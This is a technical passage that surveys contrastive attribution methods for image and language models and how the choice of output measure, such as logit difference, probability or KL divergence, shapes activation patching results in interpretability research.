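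Visser and colleagues tested the rankings by removing the top two concepts from the network's activations for 202 pairs of classes. This moved the logit difference in the expected direction more than removing random concepts did. The advantage over a ranking for the target class alone was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil. When the final layer is linear, some success is built in, because a concept's score is the amount by which the rebuilt logit difference would change without it. The test is still informative because the ten concepts only approximate the activations and can overlap. The rankings passed the test despite this approximation, but Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact sizes of the scores.

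Another test used twelve target classes and chose foils increasingly far from each target in ImageNet's hierarchy. It measured how much removing the top two concepts changed the logit difference between target and foil, and compared this with the change in a broader contrast, such as dogs against everything else. For beagle against foxhound, removing the concepts also disturbed the network's evidence for "dog". As the foil became less similar to the target, the effect on the logit difference tended to grow relative to the effect on the broader contrast. This fits the idea that close pairs share most of their evidence, but the test doesn't show whether any single concept means what a reader thinks it does.

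The choice of concepts also limits the explanation. Visser and colleagues extract concepts only from the target class, so a feature found only in foxhounds may have no matching concept, even if its absence from the image is a good reason for choosing "beagle". They suggest using a shared set of concepts for all classes as the next step.

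## How are contrastive questions put to language models?

A language model predicts each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The token has to fit its context in grammar, tense and meaning, and a map explaining its logit mixes the evidence for all of these. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) therefore proposes explaining why a model predicted one token instead of another.

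In their main example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Gradient × input for "barking" usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from". This is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" end that way too. With "crying" as the foil (the alternative to "barking"), the explanation points to "dog", and with "walking" it points to "stop", which makes a verb for something unwelcome more likely.

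Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose three words of the prompt add these amounts to the logits of four tokens:

| Token | from | dog | stop | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| barking | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| crying | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| walking | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| bark | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the map for the "barking" logit, "from" ranks first. Subtracting the map for "crying" leaves (0, 2, 0), subtracting "walking" leaves (0, 0, 2), and subtracting "bark" leaves (3, 0, 0). Each of these three foils isolates one of the decisions that the single map combines.

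Explaining the log-odds of "barking" solves only part of the problem. The map becomes (0.47, 0.84, 0.84). The word "from" loses most of its score because the most likely alternatives also end in "-ing", but "dog" and "stop" now tie because the map averages the comparisons with "crying" and "walking". With a real vocabulary, it would average thousands of comparisons.

The same thing happens in translation. Yin and Neubig used a model that translates "your" in "You cannot bring your dog here" as the formal French "votre". Without a foil, only words in the English sentence got high scores, and these can't explain the formality. With the informal "ton" as the foil, high scores also went to "Vous" and "pouvez", the formal words earlier in the French translation.

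### A test with known grammatical evidence

Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods. A language model represents each input token i as a vector xᵢ, called its embedding, so each method has to combine many numbers into one score per token. For target a and foil b, the contrastive versions are:

- Gradient norm: the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ∇ᵢ(y_a − y_b).
- Gradient × input: xᵢ · ∇ᵢ(y_a − y_b), the sum of each entry multiplied by its derivative.
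- Erasure: the change in y_a − y_b when a vector of zeros replaces xᵢ.

Gradient norm has no sign, so it shows that a token affects the choice but not which of the two outputs it favours. The subtraction must also come before the absolute values, for the reason given earlier for image maps. Erasure measures an actual change in the output, but it needs a separate model run for each input token.

To test the methods, Yin and Neubig needed predictions for which the right evidence was known. They took these from BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence and a slightly different ungrammatical one, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Here "themselves" is the target, "herself" is the foil, and a good explanation should highlight "teenagers". They wrote rules that automatically find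 the deciding word for five kinds of grammatical agreement or restriction. They say they used 12 sets, though their tables list 11.

One of their measures ranks the input tokens by score and takes 1 divided by the rank of the first deciding word. An average of 1 means that the explanation always ranked a deciding word first. Averaging their published scores over the 11 sets gives:

| Method | GPT-2: ordinary | GPT-2: contrastive | Sets improved | GPT-Neo: ordinary | GPT-Neo: contrastive | Sets improved |
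|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 7 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 3 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 9 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 9 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | – | – | 0.57 | – | – |

Contrast raised all six averages, which supports the paper's overall conclusion, but the gains were uneven. Erasure improved most consistently. On GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, contrastive gradient × input did no better than random scores.

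The contrastive version fell furthest behind the ordinary one on pairs such as "this mouse" and "this mice", where the deciding word comes right before the noun. On GPT-2, ordinary gradient × input scored 0.98 on both sets of this kind, while the contrastive version scored 0.60 and 0.51. Part of the ordinary map's success was luck, since any map that always favours the last token would be right on these pairs. In the sets with an adjective between "this" and the noun, the ordinary version scored only about 0.35, compared with 0.48 and 0.45 for the contrastive version. Yin and Neubig found that for most of the methods, contrast helped more when the deciding word was further from the target.

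Word position doesn't explain the contrastive map's own misses, though. If GPT-2 relies on "this" to choose "mouse" over "mice", the map should rank "this" first wherever it appears. When it doesn't, either the explanation is poor or GPT-2 relies on something else, and a test based on grammar can't show which.

### Can people predict the model better?

Yin and Neubig also tested whether the explanations helped people. Ten graduate students in machine learning read sentence openings, each with two possible next words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had rated more likely. For each word pair, a participant saw either no explanation or one of four kinds of map, chosen at random. The study used 20 word pairs that were easy to confuse. Ten came from BLiMP, such as "herself" and "himself", and ten were words that GPT-2 often mixed up, such as "son" and "brother". GPT-2 was right in half the examples,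 so participants couldn't succeed just by choosing the correct word.

| Explanation | Accuracy | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

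Contrastive explanations raised participants' accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for gradient × input and 1.5 for erasure, or about a dozen more correct answers out of the 800 in each condition. The estimated effect was 1.5 points after accounting for differences between participants and word pairs, with a p-value of 0.050, at the threshold for significance. The effect on usefulness ratings was clearer, at 6.3 points, but came almost entirely from erasure.

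The results are harder to interpret when split by whether GPT-2 was right. In the table above, contrast helped most when GPT-2 was wrong, by 2.5 and 5 points. In the paper's statistical table, however, the effect is −1 point for those examples and +2.6 points for the examples GPT-2 got right. Allowing for differences between participants could change the estimates, but it seems unlikely to reverse the pattern this clearly, so one of the tables may contain an error.

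Another difficulty with the design is that the map comes from the prediction participants have to guess, so it can give the answer away. In a sentence about Katherine, a colour showing that "Katherine" counted against the prediction would suggest that GPT-2 had chosen "himself". Yin and Neubig considered this a small risk for heatmaps. Participants guessed correctly 52% of the time when GPT-2 was wrong, which supports this view, because anyone who could decode the colours would have done much better than chance.

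The study is therefore weak evidence that contrast helps people predict a model's choice between two named words. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) mentions a second study, by Paranjape and colleagues (2021), in which people considered contrastive explanations more useful in a commonsense-reasoning task.

### Do people's own explanations look contrastive?

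Advocates of contrastive explanation often say that people naturally explain by contrast. Eberle and colleagues asked whether the words people pick out as evidence resemble a contrastive map more than an ordinary one.

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues used short biographies labelled by occupation to ask why a classifier labelled someone a dentist "rather than an accountant" or "rather than a surgeon". They showed that the relevant evidence can change with the foil, the alternative named in the question. Eberle and colleagues later used the same kind of biographies but kept to five medical occupations: psychologist, surgeon, nurse, dentist and physician. Three people marked the evidence in each of 100 biographies for two kinds of question, "Why is this person described as a nurse?" and "Why as a nurse rather than a physician?"

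Annotators were more selective when the question had a foil, marking four words on average instead of eight. For a surgeon who had trained in facial and neck surgery, they marked "medical degree" only when the question had no foil. Lipton's difference condition predicts this, since a physician, the foil, also has a medical degree.

But the words they marked under the two questions overlapped about as much as the words different people marked under the same question. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.40 to 0.73 across occupations. It was highest for dentists, whose biographies always contained specialised words such as "dental", and lowest for physicians, whose biographies had few such words.

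Eberle and colleagues then compared the human choices with maps from RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5, three language models they had trained further on this task. Each contrastive map explained the logit difference between the predicted occupation and the foil. With LRP, contrastive and ordinary maps agreed with the human choices almost equally well. Over all occupations, the difference was at most 0.06 in most comparisons. Eberle and colleagues concluded that people don't necessarily explain by contrast.

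For each biography, Eberle and colleagues kept as many of the map's top words as the annotators had marked. The comparison therefore tests which words a map highlights, but not whether it becomes more selective when there is a foil. Marking fewer words was the clearest effect of the foil on people.

The classifiers may also have had little shared evidence to remove. A word such as "patients" could appear in a biography from any of the five occupations, so a classifier trained only on those five gains little by responding to it. Fur mattered in the toy classifier because one of the classes was a bus. A language model's vocabulary contains many such unrelated alternatives, which is why "from" can dominate the map for "barking".

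With only two classes, the contrast made almost no difference. On film reviews labelled positive or negative, agreement between the top words in contrastive and ordinary LRP maps was 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that a two-class explanation already accounts for the only alternative. The earlier training argument for last-layer weights leads to the same conclusion. Each update moves the two classes' weights by equal and opposite amounts, so subtracting one class's map from the other's mostly doubles the original map.

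The two studies are compatible. Yin and Neubig measured whether a map helps someone guess a model's output, while Eberle and colleagues measured whether it matches what people themselves would mark. A map could do either without the other. At least for classifiers with a few similar classes, the second study does count against recommending contrastive questions on the grounds that people naturally explain by contrast.

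### Choosing a foil from a vocabulary

An image classifier's runner-up is usually a different kind of object, but a language model's may be the same word with a capital letter, a synonym or a comma. The contrast would then explain a choice of wording, when the user probably wanted to know about the content. BLiMP avoids this by providing the foil, but most text doesn't come with one.

Yin and Neubig looked for natural groups of foils. They took the ten most frequent words in each part of speech as targets and the 10,000 most frequent tokens as foils. For each target, they made contrastive maps on 500 sentences from Wikipedia articles, then grouped the foils whose maps were similar. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". For "page", one group contained plural nouns such as "icons" and "boxes". For "black", one group contained colours and another contained words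 such as "Asian", "English" and "American".

These groups show which alternatives the model separates using the same context words. In a sentence about general relativity, for instance, "relativity" was one of the words that favoured "black" over other colours, presumably because the word after "black" was "holes".

For gradient × input, though, clustering the foils' own maps, without the contrast, would have given the same groups unless the maps were rescaled first. Each contrastive map is the target's map minus the foil's, and subtracting every foil's map from the same target map doesn't change the distances between them. The clustering method, k-means, depends only on those distances, so the target affects the groups only through the choice of sentences. This doesn't apply to gradient norms, which aren't linear.

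A group can also serve as the foil. To ask why the model chose one of the tokens in group A rather than one in group B, we can compare the groups' total probabilities:

log Σ_{a∈A} exp(y_a) − log Σ_{b∈B} exp(y_b)

A contrastive question can compare two groups of tokens, A and B, using the log of the ratio of their total probabilities. The gradient of this score is a weighted average of the logit gradients for tokens in A minus a weighted average of those for tokens in B, where each token's weight is its share of its own group's probability. The score is the ordinary logit difference if each group contains one token, and the log-odds of A's token if A is one token and B is the rest of the vocabulary.

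In the invented example, comparing "barking", "crying" and "walking" as a group with "bark" gives (3, −0.21, −0.21). This answers the question "why a word ending in -ing?" and correctly identifies "from" as the main reason. Grouping capitalised and uncapitalised versions of a word would likewise keep capitalisation out of the explanation.

### Explaining failures with a correcting token

When a model makes a mistake, the obvious foil is the token it should have produced. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues applied this idea to the failures of small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. They used AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to the attention layers of language models, to explain the logit difference between a wrong token and one that would correct the error.

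A failed answer can run to hundreds of tokens, so the first problem is finding where it went wrong. Tan and colleagues define the target as the earliest token at which the answer stops following a correct course. Four large language models each proposed a token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published agreement figures, two or more proposals fell within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89% of cases, and people approved 86% to 97% of these. Exact agreement was less common, at 56% to 74%.

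The foil is the highest-ranked alternative token that corrects the answer. Tan and colleagues looked for it among the tokens the model rated most likely at that point, then among those of a stronger model. According to the main text, replacing the wrong token with the foil must lead to a correct answer. In the appendix, the foil need only "plausibly lead to a more correct continuation", and people can supply one when neither model offers a suitable token. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the foil under the model.

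Most failures didn't yield a usable pair:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Failures | Usable pairs | No wrong token identified | No correcting token identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 0% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 5% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 6.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 43.3% | 36.8% |

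The remaining losses came from answers that never ended and from logit differences that were too small. The paper's figures are not fully consistent. The losses listed for IFEval would leave 13.5% of failures usable, not the reported 20.8%. The usable shares imply about 55 cases for IFEval, 37 for MATH and 53 for EvalPlus, but an appendix described as covering every usable case on these benchmarks lists 21, 17 and 19.

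Two annotators then sorted the usable cases into three groups. In the first, the heatmap over the input made the failure clear. In the second, the heatmap didn't help, but an attribution graph (which shows how relevance passes between the model's layers) did. In the third, neither explained the failure.

The heatmap alone was enough in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. One IFEval prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where " and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted strongly against the comma but hardly did, while in a larger Qwen3 model it clearly counted against it.

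On MATH, by contrast, neither method explained a large share of the failures. In one failure, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and then favored "0" over "1" as the next digit, although the value is about 1.415. A map of the prompt can show that the model used the numbers in the question, but not where its arithmetic went wrong. Tan and colleagues think such errors need an analysis of individual neurons, whereas their graphs add up the relevance within each layer at each token.

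The most common pattern among the explained failures was too little weight on a relevant token, as with "commas". This label could fit almost any failure, because when the model chooses the wrong token, the total evidence for the correcting token must have been too weak, and someone could name a word that deserved more weight. The heatmap shows that "commas" had little effect, but it was the annotator who judged that it should have had more.

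Labelling the cases required judgement, and the annotators often disagreed. They initially agreed on the outcome in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. After they discussed the categories, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%, and agreement on the pattern of failure reached 83%.

In a more objective test on 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring input tokens one at a time until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of LRP and 3.7 with a plain gradient. The LRP maps seem to find tokens that the mistake depends on. But the test doesn't require the model to switch to the correcting token, and masking part of an instruction could replace one mistake with another.

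### What a foil that repairs the answer leaves out

Requiring the foil to repair the answer ensures that the choice being explained mattered to the outcome. If the foil were simply the runner-up, it might be equally wrong, and the map would then explain a choice between two mistakes.

The same rule limits the study to failures in which changing one token lets the model finish correctly. This excludes cases in which the model would fail whatever it wrote next and cases in which the error built up over many steps. On IFEval and GAIA2, the search for a correcting token removed about two thirds of all failures. Even when the heatmap explains most of the remaining cases on these benchmarks, it therefore explains a minority of all failures, and probably the simpler ones. Repairable failures can still be hard to explain. The search kept the largest share of failures on MATH, and those were the hardest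 to explain.

Tan and colleagues checked whether a looser rule would change the maps. They tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong answer stayed the same. Some of this stability is automatic, because every contrast for a given failure includes the map of the same wrong token. Judging by the paper's wording, each of the 12 failures already had a repairing foil. If so, the check can't show what the maps would look like for failures without one.

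Selection also affects Tan and colleagues' comparison of model sizes. They took IFEval failures of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and measured the same logit differences in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Most of the differences moved towards the correcting token, and the instructions in the prompt began to reduce the preference for the wrong one. Tan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. But they had picked cases in which the smallest model strongly preferred the wrong token, so almost any other model would prefer it less on average. Some of the foils may also have come from a larger model's list of likely tokens.

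The change in the instructions' scores is more informative because it appeared in the cases that the larger models corrected, while scores in the uncorrected cases stayed nearly the same. Running the comparison in reverse, starting from the larger model's failures, would show how much of the change comes from how the cases were selected.

### Turning a whole answer into one number

Tan and colleagues suggest moving from single tokens to phrases or reasoning steps, because some failures have no single wrong token. That requires a quantity of interest for longer text. The usual choice is the log-probability of a fixed piece of text, computed as a sum over its tokens:

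F(x; y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. The sum can cover all or part of the answer. The answer stays fixed when the prompt changes, so F measures how well a changed prompt still supports those exact words.

*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) divides a change in an answer's score, F, among the words of the prompt. The method scores the same answer twice, once with the original prompt and once with the words under study masked. Each word gets a positive or negative share, and the shares add up to the difference between the two scores.

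DeltaTrace finds the shares by replacing the derivatives used in backpropagation with slopes measured between the two runs. If an operation's input rises by 2 and its output by 1, its slope is one half, regardless of the derivative at either end. When an operation multiplies two numbers that both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them. Like integrated gradients, the method avoids the problem of flat gradients, but it uses two runs instead of a long path.

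DeltaTrace was tested with Qwen3-8B on 1,243 examples of retrieval and reasoning. One test masked the highest-ranked words step by step and recorded how fast the answer's log-probability fell. Among seven methods, DeltaTrace's ranking gave the fastest fall on 10 of 13 tasks. This test gives DeltaTrace an advantage because it uses the same kind of masking and the same score that DeltaTrace divides up. A more independent test checked whether the top-ranked text included the evidence needed for the answer. DeltaTrace did best on all ten synthetic tasks, but on HotpotQA, which has questions that combine several facts, it found all the evidence in 85.4% of examples, compared with 87.5% for AttnLRP.

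The choice of tokens to include in F matters as much as the choice of class does for an image. If a model reasons at length and then writes "so the answer is Paris", its reasoning has probably already named Paris. The final word then hardly depends on the prompt, so explaining only that word would give the prompt low scores. Explaining the full answer covers the point where the information entered, but also every choice of style. Liang and colleagues used the full answer for most tasks and only the final answer for tracing evidence through chains of variables.

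Many commercial models return text without probabilities. For these models, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses "scalarizers", functions that turn an output text into a number. Its framework, MExGen, removes or replaces parts of the prompt, has the model generate a new answer each time, and measures how similar each new answer is to the original. One scalarizer compares the two texts' embeddings, another uses a second language model to estimate how probable the original answer is given the new one, and a third estimates whether one text logically follows from the other.

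These numbers measure something different from F. Log-probability tracks the model's support for particular words, including changes too small to alter what it writes. Similarity registers only changes in the text, but it can count a paraphrase as the same answer, and it depends on the model or formula used for the comparison.

Similarity misses evidence against an answer. If the model always writes the same answer to the same prompt, and the measure is highest for identical texts, the original prompt already gets the highest possible similarity, so removing part of it cannot raise the similarity. A sentence that made the model less sure of its answer would score zero, because the model would write the same text without it. Log-probability would rise when that sentence was removed, giving the sentence a negative score.

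Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some text-only scalarizers gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities on summarising and question answering, depending on the model and the task. To the people who judged the explanations, some seemed more faithful than others that the automatic tests had rated as similar.

### Comparing two answers

Masking the prompt is a comparison between inputs, like changing the baseline of an image explanation. To ask why a model gave answer A rather than answer B, we need a comparison between outputs. The direct counterpart of the logit difference is

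D(x) = log P(A | x) − log P(B | x)

where both answers include the token that marks the end of the text. Without that token, "Paris" could never be less probable than "Paris, France", because its probability would include every way of continuing it.

If the two answers begin with the same words, those terms cancel. At the first difference, where A continues with token a and B with token b, the log-probabilities differ by the ordinary logit difference. The whole contrast is then

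D(x) = (y_a − y_b) + log P(rest of A | x, start, a) − log P(rest of B | x, start, b)

The first term is the single-token contrast that Tan and colleagues explain. The other two measure how well the prompt supports the rest of each answer after a or b. The single-token contrast is enough when a or b almost determines the rest, but it can miss the main reason for an answer when the first difference is only in wording, such as "The" versus "It".

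DeltaTrace could divide this quantity into shares without any change to the method, although Liang and colleagues don't use it that way. Running it once on each answer, with the same masked prompt as the reference, gives two sets of shares. Subtracting one set from the other gives shares that add up to the change in D.

Each extra token usually lowers an answer's total log-probability, so D may favour the shorter answer for reasons that have little to do with its content. If this penalty stays the same when the prompt changes, it doesn't affect the attributions. But the prompt can also influence length, for instance if it includes a request for a brief reply. The map will then correctly show that request as a reason for the shorter answer, even if the user only wanted to know about the facts.

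MExGen averages the log-probability over a single answer's tokens, which changes only the scale of the map. But when two answers differ in length, averaging each one before subtracting stops the tokens they share at the start from cancelling completely. If A has 5 tokens, B has 10 and they share the first 3, each shared token has a weight of 1/5 in A's average and 1/10 in B's. A tenth of its log-probability remains in the difference, so the map partly explains words on which the answers agree.

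Making the two answers more alike often works better. The user can copy the model's answer and change only the disputed words, such as a date or a name, which keeps length and style nearly the same. Prompting the model to reply with a single letter for one of two options reduces the comparison to two tokens, but this changes the prompt, and the choice of letter may depend on different factors than the original answer did.

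When a model can word its answer freely, many texts can express the same answer. The group contrast extends to this case by replacing P(A | x) with the total probability of all texts that give answer A. There are too many such texts to list, but one can estimate the total by sampling many outputs and sorting them by meaning. The estimate for answer B will be poor if the model almost never gives it, which is common when the question is why the model gave A instead.

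When only the model's text is available, one could instead measure how much closer its new answer is to A than to B, much as Lin and colleagues compared an image with two reference sets. How well this allows for differences in length and wording depends on the similarity measure. A measure that responds mainly to topic would be a bad choice, because "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" have the same topic. A measure of whether the answer implies A or B fits the question better.

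## Which output number is used when tracing a model's internal parts?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its output. They attribute that output to the network's internal parts instead of to words or pixels. These parts can be neurons, larger blocks, or learned features (directions in the network's activity that often match a recognisable concept). The researchers still have to choose one number to explain, and their choice has changed which parts seemed important.

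### How much one part adds to a logit difference

A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models, keeps a vector called the hidden state for each token. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward layers process each token separately. Each of these parts adds a vector to the hidden state. If part k adds cₖ, and we count the token's initial vector as a part, the final hidden state is h = Σₖ cₖ.

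To get the logits, the model divides h by s, a measure of its size, and takes the dot product with an output vector W for each token. (This normalisation also centres and rescales the entries of h, but we can absorb those steps into the output vectors.) For target a and foil b, the logit difference is

y_a − y_b = Σₖ cₖ · (W_a − W_b) / s + a constant

Direct logit attribution holds s fixed, so a part that writes c contributes c · (W_a − W_b) / s to the logit difference. This is gradient × input with the parts' outputs as the features, and the scores add up to the logit difference minus the constant. Removing a part would also change s and rescale the other contributions, so the score describes the part's share in the actual run, not what would happen without it.

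### "Mary" or "John"?

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured success mainly by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Some invented numbers show what this difference isolates. Suppose a model has four parts and a vocabulary of three tokens:

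| Part | Mary | John | the | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name copier | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| "A name comes next" | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Negative head | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Logit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The part that signals a name scores 0 because it raises both names equally, just as fur did for cat against dog. But the model needs this part to predict a name. Without it, the logits for "Mary", "John" and "the" would be 2, 0 and 2, so "Mary" would tie with "the". The probability of "Mary" would fall from 0.84 to 0.47, though its logit would still be 2 above that of "John".

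GPT-2 small shows a similar gap between choosing the right name and producing a name. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that the logit for "Mary" was higher than the logit for "John" 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. But the average probability of "Mary" was only 49%, so much of the rest must have gone to tokens other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. That figure may be lower than 99.3% because accuracy usually requires the right token to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, though the prompts may also differ.

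Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three "name mover" heads have a large positive effect on the logit difference. They attend to a name and write a vector that raises that name's logit. Two "negative name mover" heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest these heads may protect the model from large losses when it is wrong.

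Direct logit attribution assigns small scores to parts that affect the output mainly through other parts. The "S-inhibition" heads, for example, are essential to the behaviour, but they affect the output mainly by stopping the name movers from attending to "John". Measuring such effects requires changing the part and running the rest of the model.

### Activation patching and its shortcut

Activation patching replaces one part's output with its output on another prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, uses a similar sentence about the two names. The clean prompt ends with "John gave the bag to", so the answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the bag, so the answer becomes "John". One version of the experiment has three steps:

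1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every part.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one part's output with the saved one.

If D is the logit difference, the part's effect is the share of the lost difference that the replacement restores:

(D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

The third step needs a separate run for every part tested. Attribution patching estimates the results with a gradient instead. For a quantity of interest q and a part with output z, the estimate is

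(z_clean − z_corrupted) · ∂q/∂z

with the derivative taken on the corrupted run. *Conversations* (2025) uses this formula with the logit difference as q. It is gradient × input again, except that the change in the part's output replaces the output itself. One backward pass yields the derivatives for every part.

The full experiment makes it easier to compare quantities because each patched run produces all the logits, which a researcher can save and use to compute any measure later. The gradient shortcut needs another backward pass for each new quantity, unless it is a weighted sum of quantities already explained.

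### Logit difference, probability or divergence?

Besides the logit difference, researchers often measure the probability of the correct token or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two whole probability distributions and equals zero only when they match. The three measures rank the parts of the invented model differently:

| Part removed | Mary minus John (originally 2) | Probability of Mary (originally 0.84) | KL divergence from the original output |
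|---|---|---|---|
| Name copier | −1 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| "A name comes next" | 2 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Negative head | 3 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

Removing the negative head raises the logit difference by 1, but the probability can rise only a little because it is already high. The divergence can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether a removal helped or hurt. (Its gradient at the original output is also zero, so the gradient shortcut can't start from there.)

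Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found similar disagreements in real models. They patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on 500 "Mary" and "John" prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted prompts by swapping one name for the other, they detected both negative heads using the logit difference or the divergence, but only one of them, head 10.7, using the probability.

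On the corrupted prompts, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average. Patching head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold of 0.027. With a stronger corruption, which replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability was 0.0005. Patching then revealed neither negative head when the effect was measured by probability, but still could when it was measured by logit difference.

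This is good evidence against relying on probability here, because Wang and colleagues had also examined the two heads' weights directly. They fed names through the weights that determine what each head writes, then reversed the sign of the result. The original name was among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time. This test doesn't use the logit difference, so the negative heads are unlikely to be an artefact of that measure.

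In another experiment, the measure changed where a model seemed to look up facts. Meng and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that models retrieve a fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location mainly while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward layers of the larger GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, and compared the total effect at that last token with the effect at the subject's middle tokens:

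| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject, such as "The Colosseum" | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token mattered much more than the middle ones when measured by probability, but only slightly more, or even less, when measured by logit difference. The conclusion therefore depends on the measure, and we can't tell from this result which measure is right because nobody knows the true ratio.

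The choice of corrupted prompt can matter as much as the choice of measure. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second mention of "John", no measure detected more than one of the three name movers. When they changed the first mentions of both names instead, almost every combination of measure and corruption detected all three. Patching can reveal only parts whose outputs differ between the two prompts. If a name should come next in both prompts, the output of a part that signals only this may hardly change, in which case no measure will detect the part.

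### What can go wrong with the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the results differ. One reason is that the parts of a transformer add to logits, not to probabilities. A part that adds 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the other parts. Measures based on rank or accuracy are worse for exploration because they attribute the whole effect to whichever part pushes the right token past its rival.

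They also warn that the logit difference can give a false positive. On a corrupted prompt, the model usually gives the wrong name a high probability. A patch that merely damages the model will make its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong name's logit relative to the right name's. The logit difference then improves even though the patch restored nothing. Checking the two logits or log-probabilities separately can reveal this.

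Negative heads cause a different problem when researchers test whether a set of parts explains a behaviour. A set with half of the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones could match the full model's logit difference. The KL divergence is less prone to this because it penalises any departure from the full model's output, but it also counts changes unrelated to the choice between the names.

The advice to prefer the logit difference rests partly on one researcher's judgement, since Nanda co-wrote both papers, but others have reached similar conclusions. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which cites both papers, recommends the logit difference in general and calls the divergence reasonable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) measures the fraction by which a patch reduces the logit difference, and argues that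 this reflects the patch's success better than counting flipped answers. The model favours "Mary" by an average logit difference of 3.56, so a patch could halve that preference without changing many answers.

For multiple-choice questions with four options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the change in the average logit of all the options. This measure gives credit to parts of the model that help by lowering the wrong options' logits. It resembles the mean-centred logit, but averages over four plausible answers instead of the whole vocabulary.

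### Output nodes in attribution graphs

Patching a large part of a model shows that the part matters but not what it computes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic introduced a finer method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, built from learned features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the substitute's errors and some possible output tokens. An arrow from one node to another shows how much the first adds directly to the second. They hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed so that these contributions add up, just as direct logit attribution holds s fixed.

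In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote each word's first letter. Features for being inside an acronym also add to the "DAG" logit, but their contributions would probably cancel, at least partly, in a comparison with another acronym ending.

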